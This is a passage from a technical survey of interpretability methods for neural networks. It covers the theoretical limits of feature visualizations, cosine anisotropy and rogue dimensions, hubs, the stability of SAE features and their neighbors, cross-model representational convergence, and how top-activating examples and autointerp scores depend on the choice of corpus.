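Top-activating examples avoid translating vectors into words, but there is a similar gap between what they show and what a reader infers. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) examined this gap for feature visualizations, which are synthetic images that a program adjusts until they activate a unit as strongly as possible. They asked what these images can guarantee about the unit's response to other inputs.

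Let f be the unit's activation, a function from images to numbers between 0 and 1. Suppose the display is ideal and gives the reader an input x_max where f is highest, an input x_min where f is lowest, and the values f_max and f_min at those inputs. The reader may use any method to predict f(x) for a new input x from this information.

Guessing the midpoint of f's range, (f_max + f_min)/2, for every input keeps the error to at most half the range. Geirhos and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee a smaller maximum error. For every method and every f, some function f′ produces exactly the same display, but the method's prediction for f′ is wrong by at least half the range on some input. This remains true if the reader knows that f is a neural network, minimizes a standard training loss, is piecewise linear, or is monotonic.

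The proof uses two functions of a single number x from 0 to 1. Both have their minimum value, 0, at x = 0 and their maximum value, 1, at x = 1. One function stays at 0 until x = 0.5 and then climbs steadily to 1. The other climbs to 1 by x = 0.5 and stays there. (Tilting the flat parts slightly would make the extremes unique without affecting the point.) Both produce the same display, but at x = 0.5 one is 0 and the other is 1, so any prediction there misses at least one of them by 0.5 or more. The reader can't even reliably say whether f(0.5) is nearer to the maximum or the minimum.

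Stronger assumptions help less than one might expect:

- If f is constant, the display determines it completely, though there is nothing left to learn.
- If f is a straight line in a single input variable, two points determine it.
- If f is linear in several variables that each have a limited range, the display can still leave it undetermined. With two variables, this happens when the maximum and minimum lie at the corners (1, 0) and (0, 1), because the value at (1, 1) could then be either extreme.
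- If f is convex (it never rises above the straight line between two of its points), the guaranteed lower bound on the worst error falls from half the range to a quarter, which still prevents accurate prediction.
- If f has a known limit on its steepness, the display helps only when that limit is small. The function must need more than half of the permitted steepness just to get from its minimum to its maximum. Otherwise it has room to behave like either of the two functions above.

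The linear case covers only the last step, where a concept's activation is a linear function of the vector h(x). Many nonlinear layers lie between the input and that vector, so the activation need not be linear in the words or pixels that people look at.

Geirhos and colleagues argue that the result extends to the highest-activating examples from a dataset. Two simple functions can agree on their top five or ten inputs and still differ greatly on nearby inputs, so a longer list of maxima doesn't remove the problem. They also showed that someone with access to a network can alter such displays while barely changing its behavior on ordinary images.

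These theorems describe the worst case, so how much they matter in practice depends on how often training produces functions like those in the proof. Such functions are simple enough for a network to learn easily, but Geirhos and colleagues leave open how often this happens. People do predict the behavior of some units better than chance from the images that maximize them. The theorem allows this, since a person's habits of interpretation may happen to suit those units, but it rules out knowing from the images alone that they do.

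Testing a label on randomly sampled inputs lets us bound its error rate, which we can't do by testing it only on the inputs that activate the feature most strongly. If the label correctly predicts whether the feature fires on each of 300 inputs drawn at random from some source, we can be 95% confident that it is wrong on fewer than 1% of inputs from that source. But a rare feature would not fire on nearly all of those 300 inputs, so a useful test must also sample at random from the inputs on which it does fire, including the weak activations that a top-20 list leaves out.

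## Measured distances inside trained networks

In the later layers of several well-known language models, the vectors of two randomly chosen tokens have an average cosine above 0.5. If the vectors were spread evenly in 768 dimensions, the cosine between two unrelated ones would usually be within a few hundredths of zero. Neighbor lists from these layers could still be informative, but we would need to measure that.

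### A few dimensions dominate the cosine

Kawin Ethayarajh put a number on this excess in 2019, defining the anisotropy of a layer as the expected cosine between the vectors of two tokens drawn at random from a corpus. To estimate it, one draws n pairs of tokens and averages:

A = (1/n) [cos(f(x_1), f(y_1)) + … + cos(f(x_n), f(y_n))]

where f(x) is the layer's vector for token x. In the last layer of GPT-2, almost any two words came out as nearly identical. In the later layers of such models, random words were almost as similar to one another as two occurrences of the same word.

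This suggested that the vectors all crowd into a narrow cone. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, traced the cone to a handful of coordinates. A cosine is a sum with one term per dimension,

cos(u, v) = u_1 v_1 / (‖u‖ ‖v‖) + … + u_d v_d / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

so they could average each term separately and see which dimensions supplied the total. They ran 85,000 tokens of Wikipedia text through four early transformers, each with 768 dimensions, and sampled 500,000 pairs. If all dimensions contributed equally, each would supply about 0.13% of the average cosine. Instead, a single "rogue" dimension often supplied most of it.

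| Model and layer | Average cosine of random pairs | Share from top dimension | r² without top dimension | r² without top three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 12 | 0.885 | 76% | 0.82 | 0.23 |
| BERT, layer 11 | 0.506 | 88% | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| RoBERTa, layer 12 | 0.745 | 66% | 0.57 | 0.30 |
| XLNet, layer 11 | 0.981 | 99.6% | 0.12 | 0.15 |

A neighbor list can still be sensible when the average cosine is high. In XLNet's last layer, one coordinate averages 180, while the others average about −0.08 with a standard deviation of 0.77. If the large coordinate were exactly 180 for every token, the other 767 would add little to the length of the vectors, so any two tokens would have a cosine of about 0.99. But the differences between cosines would still come from the other dimensions, so the neighbors could be sensible. The list becomes less reliable when the large coordinate also varies a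 lot, because the cosine then depends mainly on whether two tokens have similar values there.

The last two columns of the table show the results of a test for this. Timkey and van Schijndel deleted the top dimensions, recomputed every cosine, and calculated r², the share of the variance in the original cosines that the new ones account for. In layer 11 of BERT, deleting one of the 768 dimensions reduced r² to only 5%, so different pairs now looked most similar. In Word2Vec and GloVe, two older models that give each word a single fixed vector, r² stayed above 95% even without the top three dimensions.

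The rogue dimensions responded mostly to periods and to the first position in the input, and had little to do with meaning. In layers 2 to 11 of GPT-2, pairs of tokens in first position had an average cosine similarity above 0.99, compared with 0.62 for tokens elsewhere. The researchers set each dimension to zero and measured how much the model's predictions changed. In the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, removing the dimensions that dominated the cosine hardly changed the predictions. The mismatch between a dimension's effect on the cosine and its effect on predictions was milder in BERT. A token's nearest neighbors can therefore depend on dimensions that the model barely uses at that layer.

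The repair is simple. Standardization subtracts each dimension's mean μ_i over a corpus and divides by its standard deviation σ_i:

z_i = (x_i − μ_i) / σ_i

Timkey and van Schijndel tested standardization by comparing cosines with people's similarity ratings for 4,577 pairs of words. It improved the match in nearly every layer of every model, except for the early layers of BERT. After standardization, the last layers matched human ratings about as well as the middle ones, or better, so they still contained the information about word meaning that earlier studies had concluded was lost.

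Subtracting only the mean was not enough in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, because their rogue dimensions still varied far more than the other dimensions. Like whitening, standardization makes the neighbors depend somewhat on the choice of text.

### Frequent words look less similar than they are

Word frequency distorts cosines too. In *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity*, Zhou, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2022) used 5,423 pairs of sentences that share a word, each labeled by whether the word means the same thing in both. For example, "carry" has different meanings in "carry your camping gear" and "sound carries well over water". They computed the cosine between BERT's two vectors for the word and counted a pair as "same meaning" if the cosine exceeded 0.8, the threshold that worked best on the training examples.

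This rule was right about 66% of the time, but for common words it identified the same meaning too rarely. Among the most frequent tenth of the examples, people labeled 54% as having the same meaning, while the cosine rule classified only 25% that way. The effect remained after Zhou and colleagues controlled for the number of dictionary senses a word has. It also appeared in a second dataset, which includes pairs of different words that people had rated for similarity from 1 to 10.

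A likely reason is that the vectors for common words spread out more. For each of 39,621 words, the researchers took the vectors of ten occurrences and found the smallest sphere containing them. The sphere's radius had a correlation of 0.62 with the logarithm of the word's frequency. If a word's occurrences cover a larger region, more of them will lie far from any given vector, even when the meaning is the same.

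So the same cosine can indicate a closer match in meaning for common words than for rare ones, and a fixed cutoff will tend to leave out good neighbors of common words. A simple correction for frequency doesn't fix this. When Zhou and colleagues predicted human ratings from cosine and other features, adding frequency raised explained variance only from 44.3% to 44.6%.

### When rank-based measures beat cosine

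An alternative to repairing the vectors is to use a rank-based measure, which replaces each coordinate with its rank within its own vector and then correlates the ranks. For example, the vectors u = (100, 1, 2, 3) and v = (100, 3, 2, 1) have a cosine of 0.9996, although their last three coordinates run in opposite orders. Their rank correlation is only 0.2, because the 100 counts only as the largest entry, however large it is.

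Parupudi (2026), in *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings*, worked out when this helps. Parupudi tested 19 similarity measures on 19 models that turn sentences into vectors, using seven datasets with reference judgments about pairs of sentences. Each measure was scored by its rank correlation with those judgments. Parupudi calls a model "crowded" if one coordinate holds more than 1% of the total variance. Nine models were crowded. The most extreme was GPT-2, where one coordinate held 41% of the variance.

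The best alternative beat cosine by 0.055 on average on the crowded models, but by only 0.001 on the ten others, which is no advantage in practice. The measures that did best were the rank-based one and several that add up absolute differences between coordinates. Both kinds limit the influence of a single large coordinate. Ordinary Euclidean distance did not improve on cosine.

The share of variance in the top coordinate predicted the size of the gain, with a rank correlation of 0.86 across the 19 models. How a model was trained predicted the gain less reliably. Most models fine-tuned to produce similarity scores were well spread and most plain language models were crowded, but each group had one exception, and in both exceptions the gain matched the model's geometry rather than its training. Parupudi also removed the ten directions with the most variance from each crowded model, which eliminated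 87% of the alternatives' advantage. Removing ten random directions eliminated 10%.

These results matter for interpretability because it usually studies the internal vectors of language models that were not fine-tuned for similarity. Researchers should check such models for crowding before relying on their cosines. Removing the ten directions only partly solved the problem, raising cosine's average score on the crowded models from 0.32 to 0.42, still well below its 0.60 on the well-spread models. Removal made cosine slightly worse on the well-spread models, so it shouldn't be a routine step.

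### Which hubs are meaningless

Hubs, points that appear on very many neighbor lists, are common in trained language models but don't always cause problems. Nielsen and colleagues looked for them in five models with about 7 billion parameters each, using three collections of 50,000 short contexts. They counted a point as a hub if it was among the ten nearest neighbors of at least 100 others.

When a model compares a context with its vocabulary to predict the next token, the hubs are tokens such as "the", "and" and the comma. In every model, at least one token was among the ten most likely continuations of more than 10,000 contexts. It makes sense to predict these tokens often, because they are frequent. The hubs also varied with the text. When a model called Pythia read a mixed collection, a hub's number of appearances had a correlation of 0.71 with its frequency in that collection, but only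 0.25 with its frequency in a corpus of books. Pythia's top prediction was right 39% of the time when it was a hub, compared with 28% for other tokens.

The hubs were meaningless when Nielsen and colleagues compared contexts with each other or tokens with each other. Hub contexts appeared as neighbors of texts with quite different meanings. Hub tokens were mostly junk, such as long runs of spaces in Pythia and fragments like "remn" and "glimp" in another model, OLMo. How often these tokens appeared as neighbors was unrelated to how often they occur in text.

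In three of the five models, junk hubs appeared even though the distances between tokens did not concentrate, so concentration can't fully explain the hubs. Switching to cosine avoided high hubness only in OLMo.

The meaningless hubs occur in the same comparisons that people use to explain concepts by their neighbors. A useful precaution is to count how many other neighbor lists each neighbor appears on and to discount the hubs.

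### How close SAE features are to their neighbors

The measurements so far concern tokens, contexts and sentences. The decoder vectors of SAE features may behave differently.

Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) examined how close each decoder vector is to its nearest neighbor in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*. They were worried about concepts that vary continuously, like points on a circle. A sparse autoencoder can cover a circle with many features that each fire on a short arc. With 24 evenly spaced features, neighboring decoder vectors would be 15 degrees apart, with a cosine of 0.97. A neighbor list would then show pieces of one concept, which a reader could easily mistake for several related concepts.

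They found little sign of this in Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models. At layer 12 of Gemma-2-2b, nearest-neighbor cosines were far higher than random directions would produce, but few were close to 1. Some SAEs had between 10 and 100 features with a neighbor at a cosine above 0.97. In the one that the researchers inspected, which had about 262,000 features, all of those neighbors were dead, meaning that they never fired in a sample of more than 250 million tokens. The live features paired with them often represented single digits or letters. Neighbor lists should leave out dead features, because they have no activating examples from which anyone could name them.

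In the image classifier Inception-v1, by contrast, a substantial fraction of the 7,680 features in an SAE for one layer had a nearly identical neighbor. Michaud and colleagues note that these may be duplicates, which this kind of SAE training does little to discourage. We learn nothing new about a duplicated feature from its nearest neighbor.

Features whose decoder vectors have a higher cosine tend to have closer meanings, but the relation is loose. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, compared decoder cosines with the similarity of the features' written explanations, measured with text embeddings, and found a Spearman rank correlation of 0.42. If the two quantities followed a joint normal distribution, then of two pairs of features, the pair with the higher decoder cosine would have the more similar explanations about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Some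 of the looseness may come from the measurement, since explanations can be wrong and text embeddings are imperfect.

One of their examples shows how a close neighbor can mislead. In an SAE for a small Pythia model, one feature fires on definite articles such as "the" and another on possessives such as "whose". Their decoder vectors have a cosine of 0.74, but their encoder vectors have a cosine of only 0.21. In a sample of text, the features fired 316 and 57 times, but only 7 times together. Yet they affect the output in nearly the same way. When Zhang and Wang added each decoder vector where neither feature was active, both made the same target word more likely, and their changes to the output had a cosine of 0.94.

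In this case, the decoder neighbor correctly indicates that the feature has a similar effect but gives little information about when it fires. This fits Bricken and colleagues' conjecture that features lie close together because they affect the output in similar ways. About 21% of pairs with closely aligned decoder vectors also fired at largely separate positions. Close pairs were more common among the features that account for the most activation, so near-duplicates are most likely among the features researchers will encounter most.

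### Training the dictionary again

A concept's neighbor list can also change because retraining an SAE changes the features it learns. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, trained SAEs on the same activations from different random starting points. They compared two dictionaries by pairing their features one to one to maximize the average absolute cosine similarity. The highest average was about 0.80, for an SAE that keeps only a fixed number of the largest activations on each token. They chose the settings that gave the most consistent dictionaries, so 0.80 is closer to a best case than a typical one. For standard SAEs, they cite earlier work in which two runs shared as little as 30% of their features.

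Consistency depended strongly on how often a feature fires. These are the results for the best type of SAE, trained on the 160-million-parameter version of Pythia:

| Firings per million tokens | Features | Average cosine with partner |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 2.4 | 127 | 0.51 |
| 2.4 to 54 | 2,542 | 0.74 |
| 54 to 1,200 | 10,013 | 0.84 |
| 1,200 to 26,700 | 3,548 | 0.89 |
| 26,700 to 592,200 | 33 | 0.96 |

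These numbers describe features one at a time, but we can estimate what they imply for neighbors. Suppose features a and b have partners a′ and b′ in a second run, with cosines α and β to the originals, and suppose that whatever changed in each is unrelated to everything else. Then

cos(a′, b′) ≈ α β cos(a, b)

Suppose that a has a rare neighbor with a cosine of 0.5 and a common neighbor with a cosine of 0.4. If β is 0.51 for the rare one and 0.96 for the common one, the new cosines are about 0.26α and 0.38α. The common neighbor now ranks above the rare one, though the model hasn't changed. Real changes between runs may be less random than this, but rare concepts are at greater risk of dropping off a list of nearest neighbors. This is a problem for safety work, where the concept of interest may be rare.

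Two runs can disagree without either being wrong. In a test on synthetic data, Song and colleagues gave an SAE 160 features to represent 80 true directions. The learned features had an average cosine similarity of 0.95 with the true directions but only 0.77 with another run's features, because each run used its spare features differently.

In the same study, a language model rated how similar the descriptions of paired features were, from 1 to 10. Pairs with a cosine above 0.58 averaged 8.3, pairs between 0.34 and 0.58 averaged 4.1, and pairs below 0.11 averaged 1.7. So a very high cosine usually indicates the same concept. But a neighbor list is supposed to show related concepts rather than copies, and much of it will fall in the middle range, where similarity of meaning is far less certain.

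### Different models agree about neighbors

Neighborhoods look more reliable when researchers compare different models on the same inputs. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that models' representations converge as the models become more capable, even between text and image models. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) asked how much of the evidence would remain after correcting for chance.

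They used 1,024 images with captions and compared 12 language models with 17 vision models, which makes 204 pairs. A local measure of agreement takes each item's ten nearest neighbors among the captions in the language model, and among the images in the vision model, and counts the overlap. If N_X(i) and N_Y(i) are the two sets of neighbors for item i, the score is the average over all items of

|N_X(i) ∩ N_Y(i)| / 10

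Global measures instead use the similarities between all the items at once. The main one, centered kernel alignment (CKA), compares the two models' complete tables of similarities.

Chance affects these measures differently. For unrelated models, the expected neighbor overlap is 10/1,023, or about 1%, whatever the number of dimensions. The expected CKA score grows with the ratio of dimensions to items, so wider models look more alike even if they are unrelated. If researchers try every pair of layers and report the best score, any measure will also favor deeper models, because they have more pairs that could match by chance.

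The correction, which Gröger and colleagues call null calibration, works as follows:

1. Compute the score for every pair of layers and keep the highest, s.
2. Shuffle the captions so that they no longer belong to their images, using the same shuffle in every layer, and find the highest score again.
3. Repeat the shuffling many times, and set a threshold τ that shuffled data exceed only about 5% of the time.
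4. Report max((s − τ) / (1 − τ), 0), which is 0 for anything at or below the threshold and 1 for perfect agreement.

In a made-up example, a CKA score of 0.50 with a threshold of 0.45 gives an adjusted score of 0.09, while a neighbor overlap of 0.15 with a threshold of 0.02 gives 0.13. Neighbor overlap is the better evidence of agreement here, despite its lower raw score.

Before calibration, the CKA score had a correlation of 0.86 with the capability of the language model. Afterwards it was 0.45. For neighbor overlap, the correlation stayed near 0.85. More capable models therefore do agree more about which items are neighbors. They did not agree about how far apart the neighbors were, since a version of CKA that is sensitive to small distances showed no alignment after calibration. (The correlation of 0.85 describes how overlap rises with capability, not how large the overlap is.)

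*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) replies that this comparison changes two things at once. Neighbor overlap is local and depends only on which items are related, while CKA is global and depends on numerical similarities. To separate the two differences, the paper introduces a global measure that doesn't compare numerical distances. It connects each model's items into a minimum spanning tree, the set of links with the smallest total length that joins all the items, and counts the links that two models share. After calibration, all 204 pairs of models agreed more than expected by chance on this measure too, and agreement generally rose with capability.

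They then gave each shared link only partial credit if its length differed between the models:

exp(−|log D_X − log D_Y| / τ)

where D_X and D_Y are the rescaled lengths of the link in the two models, and τ now sets how much difference is tolerated. At τ = 0.1, a 10% difference in length leaves 39% of the credit. At that setting, the local measure kept 39% of its original score and the global one 35%. At τ = 0.01, both kept about 6%. A stricter rule has to lower the scores, but the rise with capability also flattened, which is better evidence that the distances themselves don't converge.

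The tree measure is less global than it sounds. If no two distances are equal, the minimum spanning tree includes every item's link to its nearest neighbor, and these links make up at least half of the tree. The rank correlation of 0.97 between the tree measure and neighbor overlap across pairs of models is therefore unsurprising. Still, the two groups agree that the identity of an item's neighbors carries over between models to some extent, and that the numerical distances carry over much less. Listing a cosine beside each neighbor's name therefore suggests more precision than these results support.

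Agreement between models doesn't show that they match human meaning. Models learn from overlapping collections of text and images, so they can pick up the same regularities. These may only reflect which words occur together, as in the experiment by Prieto and colleagues.

Shuffling the captions also tests only whether the models have anything in common. Suppose the 1,024 items fall into 32 equal groups, such as maps, portraits and churches, and each model's 10 nearest neighbors for an item are a random selection from that item's group. Each item has 31 possible neighbors, so the expected overlap is 10/31, or 32%, which is about 33 times the chance level, even though the models share no information about which churches are most alike. Gröger and colleagues acknowledge that grouped data call for shuffles that preserve the groups. Such shuffles would still compare the models only with each other.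 To find out whether the models' neighbors match human judgments of meaning, researchers have to ask people, as the word-similarity studies did. The neighbors in these studies were also words or whole inputs, while a neighborhood explanation of an SAE feature depends on directions that the dictionary has learned.

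## How top-activating examples depend on the dataset

A neuron's top-activating examples depend on both the neuron and the dataset a researcher searches. If the dataset contains no legal contracts, none will appear among the top examples, however strongly the neuron responds to contracts. Searching two ordinary collections of English text can even produce two clear but unrelated explanations of the same neuron.

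### One neuron, three explanations

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) ran into this problem while looking for meaningful neurons in BERT, a language model from 2018. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, they represented each sentence by the last layer's vector for a special token that BERT places at the start of its input. They could then list the sentences with the highest activation on any of the 768 neurons.

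The top-activating sentences for neuron 221 followed a clear but different pattern in each of three datasets, although the model was the same. Among 164,246 questions from Quora, the top ones were about the meaning of songs by Eric Clapton, Johnny Cash and Tears for Fears. Among 58,645 sentences from Wikipedia, the top ones opened with a date and reported an event, such as a pilot ramming a German bomber in September 1940. Among 198,085 sentences from online novels, the top ones described characters pulling a document from a briefcase, a business card from a pocket and a walkie-talkie from a coat. Someone who searched only one of these datasets would have had no reason to doubt the label they drew from it.

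To find out how common this is, they added a second Wikipedia sample, for a total of 624,712 sentences in four corpora. Annotators then looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences, which were either the top ten for a neuron, the top ten for a random direction, or ten random sentences. Two people judged each set without knowing which kind it was. A pattern could be any shared property, such as a topic, a phrase or a sentence length.

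| Ten sentences chosen by | Sets judged | Both annotators saw a pattern | Annotators disagreed | Average sentences fitting the pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A neuron's activation | 25 | 80% | 8% | 6.8 |
| A random direction's activation | 33 | 82% | 18% | 6.9 |
| Chance | 29 | 14% | 38% | 5.1 |

The annotators weren't simply imagining the patterns, since they rarely agreed on one in random sentences. But random directions produced patterns as often as neurons did. Nobody had any reason to think that the network used those directions, so a coherent top-ten list is poor evidence that a direction stands for a concept. (The next section applies the same comparison to whole networks with random weights.)

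Across the four corpora, each neuron had on average 2.5 different patterns. A neuron that detected one concept everywhere would have had one.

The three labels could all be correct but incomplete, because many neurons respond to several concepts. Neuron 221 might respond to song questions, dated events and people taking things out of their coats. Even so, someone who saw only the Quora list would have no reason to suspect the other two.

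### Why a random direction gives a coherent list

This happens partly because the corpora occupy separate regions of BERT's representation space. A linear classifier could identify with high accuracy which corpus a sentence came from, using only its vector. The Quora sentences furthest along a given direction are therefore unlikely to resemble the sentences from novels that are furthest along it.

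Pooling the corpora can hide this problem rather than solve it. Bolukbasi and colleagues took each neuron's top ten sentences from each corpus and compared their activations for every pair of corpora. The two ranges overlapped in only 38% of cases. In the other 62%, every sentence on one list activated the neuron more strongly than every sentence on the other, so a top-ten list from the pooled text would have contained sentences from only one corpus.

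Separate regions explain why the patterns differ, but not why there are patterns at all. For that, Bolukbasi and colleagues point to local coherence: sentences with similar content lie close together in the space. Let v be any direction of length 1, and let x and y be the vectors of two sentences. Then

|v · x − v · y| ≤ ‖x − y‖

so two sentences that lie close together have similar activations along every direction, including a random one. If a tight cluster of sentences about song lyrics lies at the edge of a corpus, and one of them has the highest activation along v, the rest will have nearly the same activation and may fill the list. A top-activating list is then partly a list of the first sentence's nearest neighbors. The direction only determines which cluster gets chosen.

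Bolukbasi and colleagues tested this with a "locality score". For each top-activating sentence, they took its dot products with its ten nearest neighbors in the whole space, and also its dot products with the other sentences on the list. They made a histogram of each set and measured the overlap:

L = Σ min(h_1(i), h_2(i)) / Σ max(h_1(i), h_2(i))

where h_1(i) and h_2(i) are the heights of the two histograms in bin i. The score is 1 if the histograms are identical and 0 if they have nothing in common. It averaged 0.026 for lists in which annotators had found a pattern and 0.010 for the others, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.0004).

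Bolukbasi and colleagues conclude that the patterns come "primarily" from local geometry, which is more than these numbers support. Both scores are close to zero, so even in the lists with patterns, the sentences were usually less similar to one another than nearest neighbors are. Within single corpora, the difference was statistically significant for Quora and the novels but not for the two Wikipedia samples. The score also doesn't distinguish a local cluster from a direction that has the same meaning everywhere, since either would put similar sentences on the list. They acknowledge this, but add that a direction whose pattern changes with the corpus can't have one meaning everywhere. The evidence supports the weaker claim that clusters contribute to many of the patterns.

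The same sentences also appear on many neurons' lists. In the Quora data, the 1% of sentences furthest from all the others filled 48% of the places on the neurons' top-ten lists. One question about a Snoop Dogg lyric was on the lists of 56 neurons. Such sentences recur much as hubs do among nearest neighbors, although hubs tend to lie near the center of the data and these lie at its edge. These outlying sentences don't explain the whole effect, because it persisted when the researchers left out the most distant 1% or even 10% of sentences.

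Some of BERT's directions do have a meaning that carries over between corpora. In another test, Bolukbasi and colleagues divided each corpus into five equal groups by a neuron's activation and counted how often 915 common tokens occurred in each group. For some pairs of neuron and token, the token became steadily more common, or steadily less common, from the lowest group to the highest. This would happen by chance for 1.7% of pairs. It happened for between 23% and 30% of pairs in a single corpus, but for only 1.9% in all four, so most of the trends were specific to some of the corpora. Still, 1.9% is more than the roughly 0.5% expected if trends in different corpora were unrelated, a figure obtained by multiplying the four rates. Top-ten lists are a poor way to find the directions that carry over, because every sentence contains several concepts and the list may group around the wrong one.

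The study covers only one old model, with one vector per sentence from the last layer and an informal look at two earlier layers. Its six annotators differed a lot, with one finding 0.56 patterns per direction and another 1.6. The study also predates sparse autoencoders (SAEs) for language models. An SAE feature is inactive on most text, so an arbitrary cluster should be less likely to appear among its top-activating examples.

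### How stable are the scores for SAE features?

Researchers working with SAE features rarely read the top-activating examples themselves. They usually use automated interpretability to describe the features and score the descriptions. If the choice of text affected the result, we might hope to see that in the score.

van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) tested whether these scores are stable enough for that in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*. They used SAEs for two models, the small Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, a Swiss multilingual model. They aimed for about 250 features per experiment and normally wrote each description from a feature's ten strongest texts, each 32 tokens long. They then changed one part of the procedure at a time:

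- the corpus: the Pile, C4 (cleaned web text), Wikipedia or computer code from GitHub
- the examples: five random draws of ten texts from the feature's 100 strongest
- the explainer: Gemini Flash or GPT-4o mini
- the wording: the original description or one of three paraphrases

Of the four scores, "simulation" is the correlation between actual activations and those a model predicts from the description. "Detection" measures how well a model can use the description to tell activating texts from random ones. "Fuzzing" is the same test applied to marked tokens within a text, and "purity" measures whether the texts that fit the description are the ones with the highest activations.

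To measure stability, van der Ben and colleagues used the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), the share of all variation in the scores that comes from lasting differences between features:

ICC = σ²_between / (σ²_between + σ²_within)

Here σ²_between is the variance between features and σ²_within is the variance in one feature's score when the procedure changes. Suppose the features' typical scores have a standard deviation of 0.2. If one feature's score has a standard deviation of 0.1 across runs, the ICC is 0.04/(0.04 + 0.01) = 0.8, and a single run is a good guide to which features have better descriptions. If the score's standard deviation across runs is 0.4, the ICC is 0.04/(0.04 + 0.16) = 0.2, and a single run is little help. By a common convention, an ICC of 0.75 or more is good and one below 0.5 is poor.

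| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.08 / 0.02 | 0.12 / 0.11 |
| Random draw of examples | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.35 / 0.16 | −0.01 / −0.08 |
| Explainer | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.30 / 0.13 | 0.48 / 0.29 |
| Wording | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 | 0.65 / 0.85 |

(The first number in each cell is for Pythia-160M and the second for Apertus-8B. An ICC estimated from data can fall slightly below zero, which means that the data show no lasting differences between features.)

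Every ICC is poor when the corpus or the examples change. A low ICC across corpora can be legitimate, because a feature for Python code should behave differently on Wikipedia. But van der Ben and colleagues also found instability between the Pile and C4, which are both general collections of text, so specialized features can't fully explain the low values. Instability across the random draws is harder to justify, because all five draws came from the same 100 texts for each feature, and only chance determines which ten a researcher gets.

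Some of this instability affected all the features together. On Pythia-160M, the average simulation score across all features was 0.52 in one draw and −0.12 in another, and the ICC for draws counts such a shift as disagreement. But the ranking of features also changed. For every score except fuzzing, the ten highest-scoring features in one draw overlapped with those in another about as much as chance would predict, or less. With a couple of hundred features to choose from, the overlap expected by chance is less than one feature out of ten.

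The descriptions changed much less than the scores. Van der Ben and colleagues embedded each description and measured the cosine similarity between versions for the same feature. The average was about 0.88 to 0.89 between draws and 0.82 to 0.84 between corpora. For one Pythia feature, all five draws gave nearly identical descriptions, yet its simulation score ranged from −0.18 to 0.73. This suggests that much of the noise comes from the texts used for scoring.

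Descriptions of SAE features may still have the BERT problem. Text embeddings can give unrelated sentences a high cosine, so 0.84 is hard to interpret without knowing how similar the descriptions of two different features would be. The paraphrases provide some reference. Their average cosine was about 0.94 or 0.95, so changing the corpus changed a description more than rewording it did.

The study tests whether scores are reliable, not whether the descriptions are true. A wrong description could get the same score every time, particularly since the detection score takes its positive examples from the feature's ten strongest texts. But a score must be reliable to be useful. Someone who picks the best-described features from a single run, to steer with or monitor, is mostly picking at random among those that happened to score well. The results cover one layer of each model and a single scoring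 model, so scores may be more stable in other settings.

The corpus also determines which features have any activating texts to describe them by. Of the 258 Pythia features with at least one activating text in the Pile sample, 215 also had at least one in Wikipedia, and 190 had at least one in all four corpora. For Apertus-8B, requiring ten activating texts instead of one removed about half of the features.

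### What the strongest examples leave out

Using more text doesn't make a top-ten list more representative, because it finds more extreme examples. The top ten are the strongest 0.1% of a corpus of 10,000 texts, but the strongest 0.0001% of a corpus of 10 million. These more extreme examples may tell us less about the texts on which the feature ordinarily fires.

The Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet is a good test because its label is among the most convincing in the field. Templeton and colleagues had another model rate how well the feature's activations fit the label. Strong activations fit very well, but the fit got worse as the activations weakened. The same happened with a feature for transit infrastructure, whose weak activations included mechanical repair instructions describing which holes to put the parts through.

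Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025) note in *Circuit Insights* that a feature's activations are typically skewed heavily toward zero, so weak activations are usually the most common. The label "Golden Gate Bridge" could therefore fit all of the feature's strongest activations but not most of its activations overall. Templeton and colleagues' written account supports only a weaker claim, that the label becomes less accurate at lower activations, and they add that weak activations often keep some connection to it.

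They give several possible reasons. The strength of an activation may represent the model's confidence that a concept is present, or the feature may respond strongly to central cases and weakly to related ones. The SAE may have separated the concepts imperfectly, or other overlapping features may interfere. The label may also be slightly wrong in a way that only becomes visible at low activations. If strength represents confidence, the label is right and the weak activations are doubtful cases of the same concept, whereas a slightly wrong label misdescribes even the strong activations.

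Templeton and colleagues aren't very worried about this, because the largest activations affect the model's behavior most, and setting very small ones to zero hardly worsens the SAE's reconstruction. That is a fair point about any one token, but over a whole text the number of weak activations also matters. If a feature fires once with strength 10 and 99 times with strength 1, the strong activation makes up 9% of the total activation (10 out of 109) and 50% of the total squared activation (100 out of 199). How much the label leaves out depends on which total matters for the question. If someone uses the feature as an alarm, the number of activations may matter more than either total, because each of the 99 weak ones could set it off.

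As with polysemantic neurons, a feature's top examples can leave out a second meaning. Suppose a feature activates between 8 and 10 on chess and between 5 and 7 on court cases. A list of its top ten examples will then contain only chess, even if court cases are far more common. Golimblevskaia and colleagues point out that some SAE features have several meanings.

The format of the examples can mislead as well. Most tools show a few words on either side of the token where the feature fires. In *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini, 2026), five PhD students used one such tool, and some found that the snippets had too little context to show what a feature represents. Copying a snippet into the tool's test box didn't always reproduce the activation, because words outside the snippet had contributed to it.

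### Similar texts on which a feature stays silent

A feature's activating examples, strong or weak, don't include the texts on which it should fire but doesn't. Even if all of its examples are harmful requests, the feature may fire on only some harmful requests. We need to know the feature's sensitivity, which is the probability that it fires on texts like its examples.

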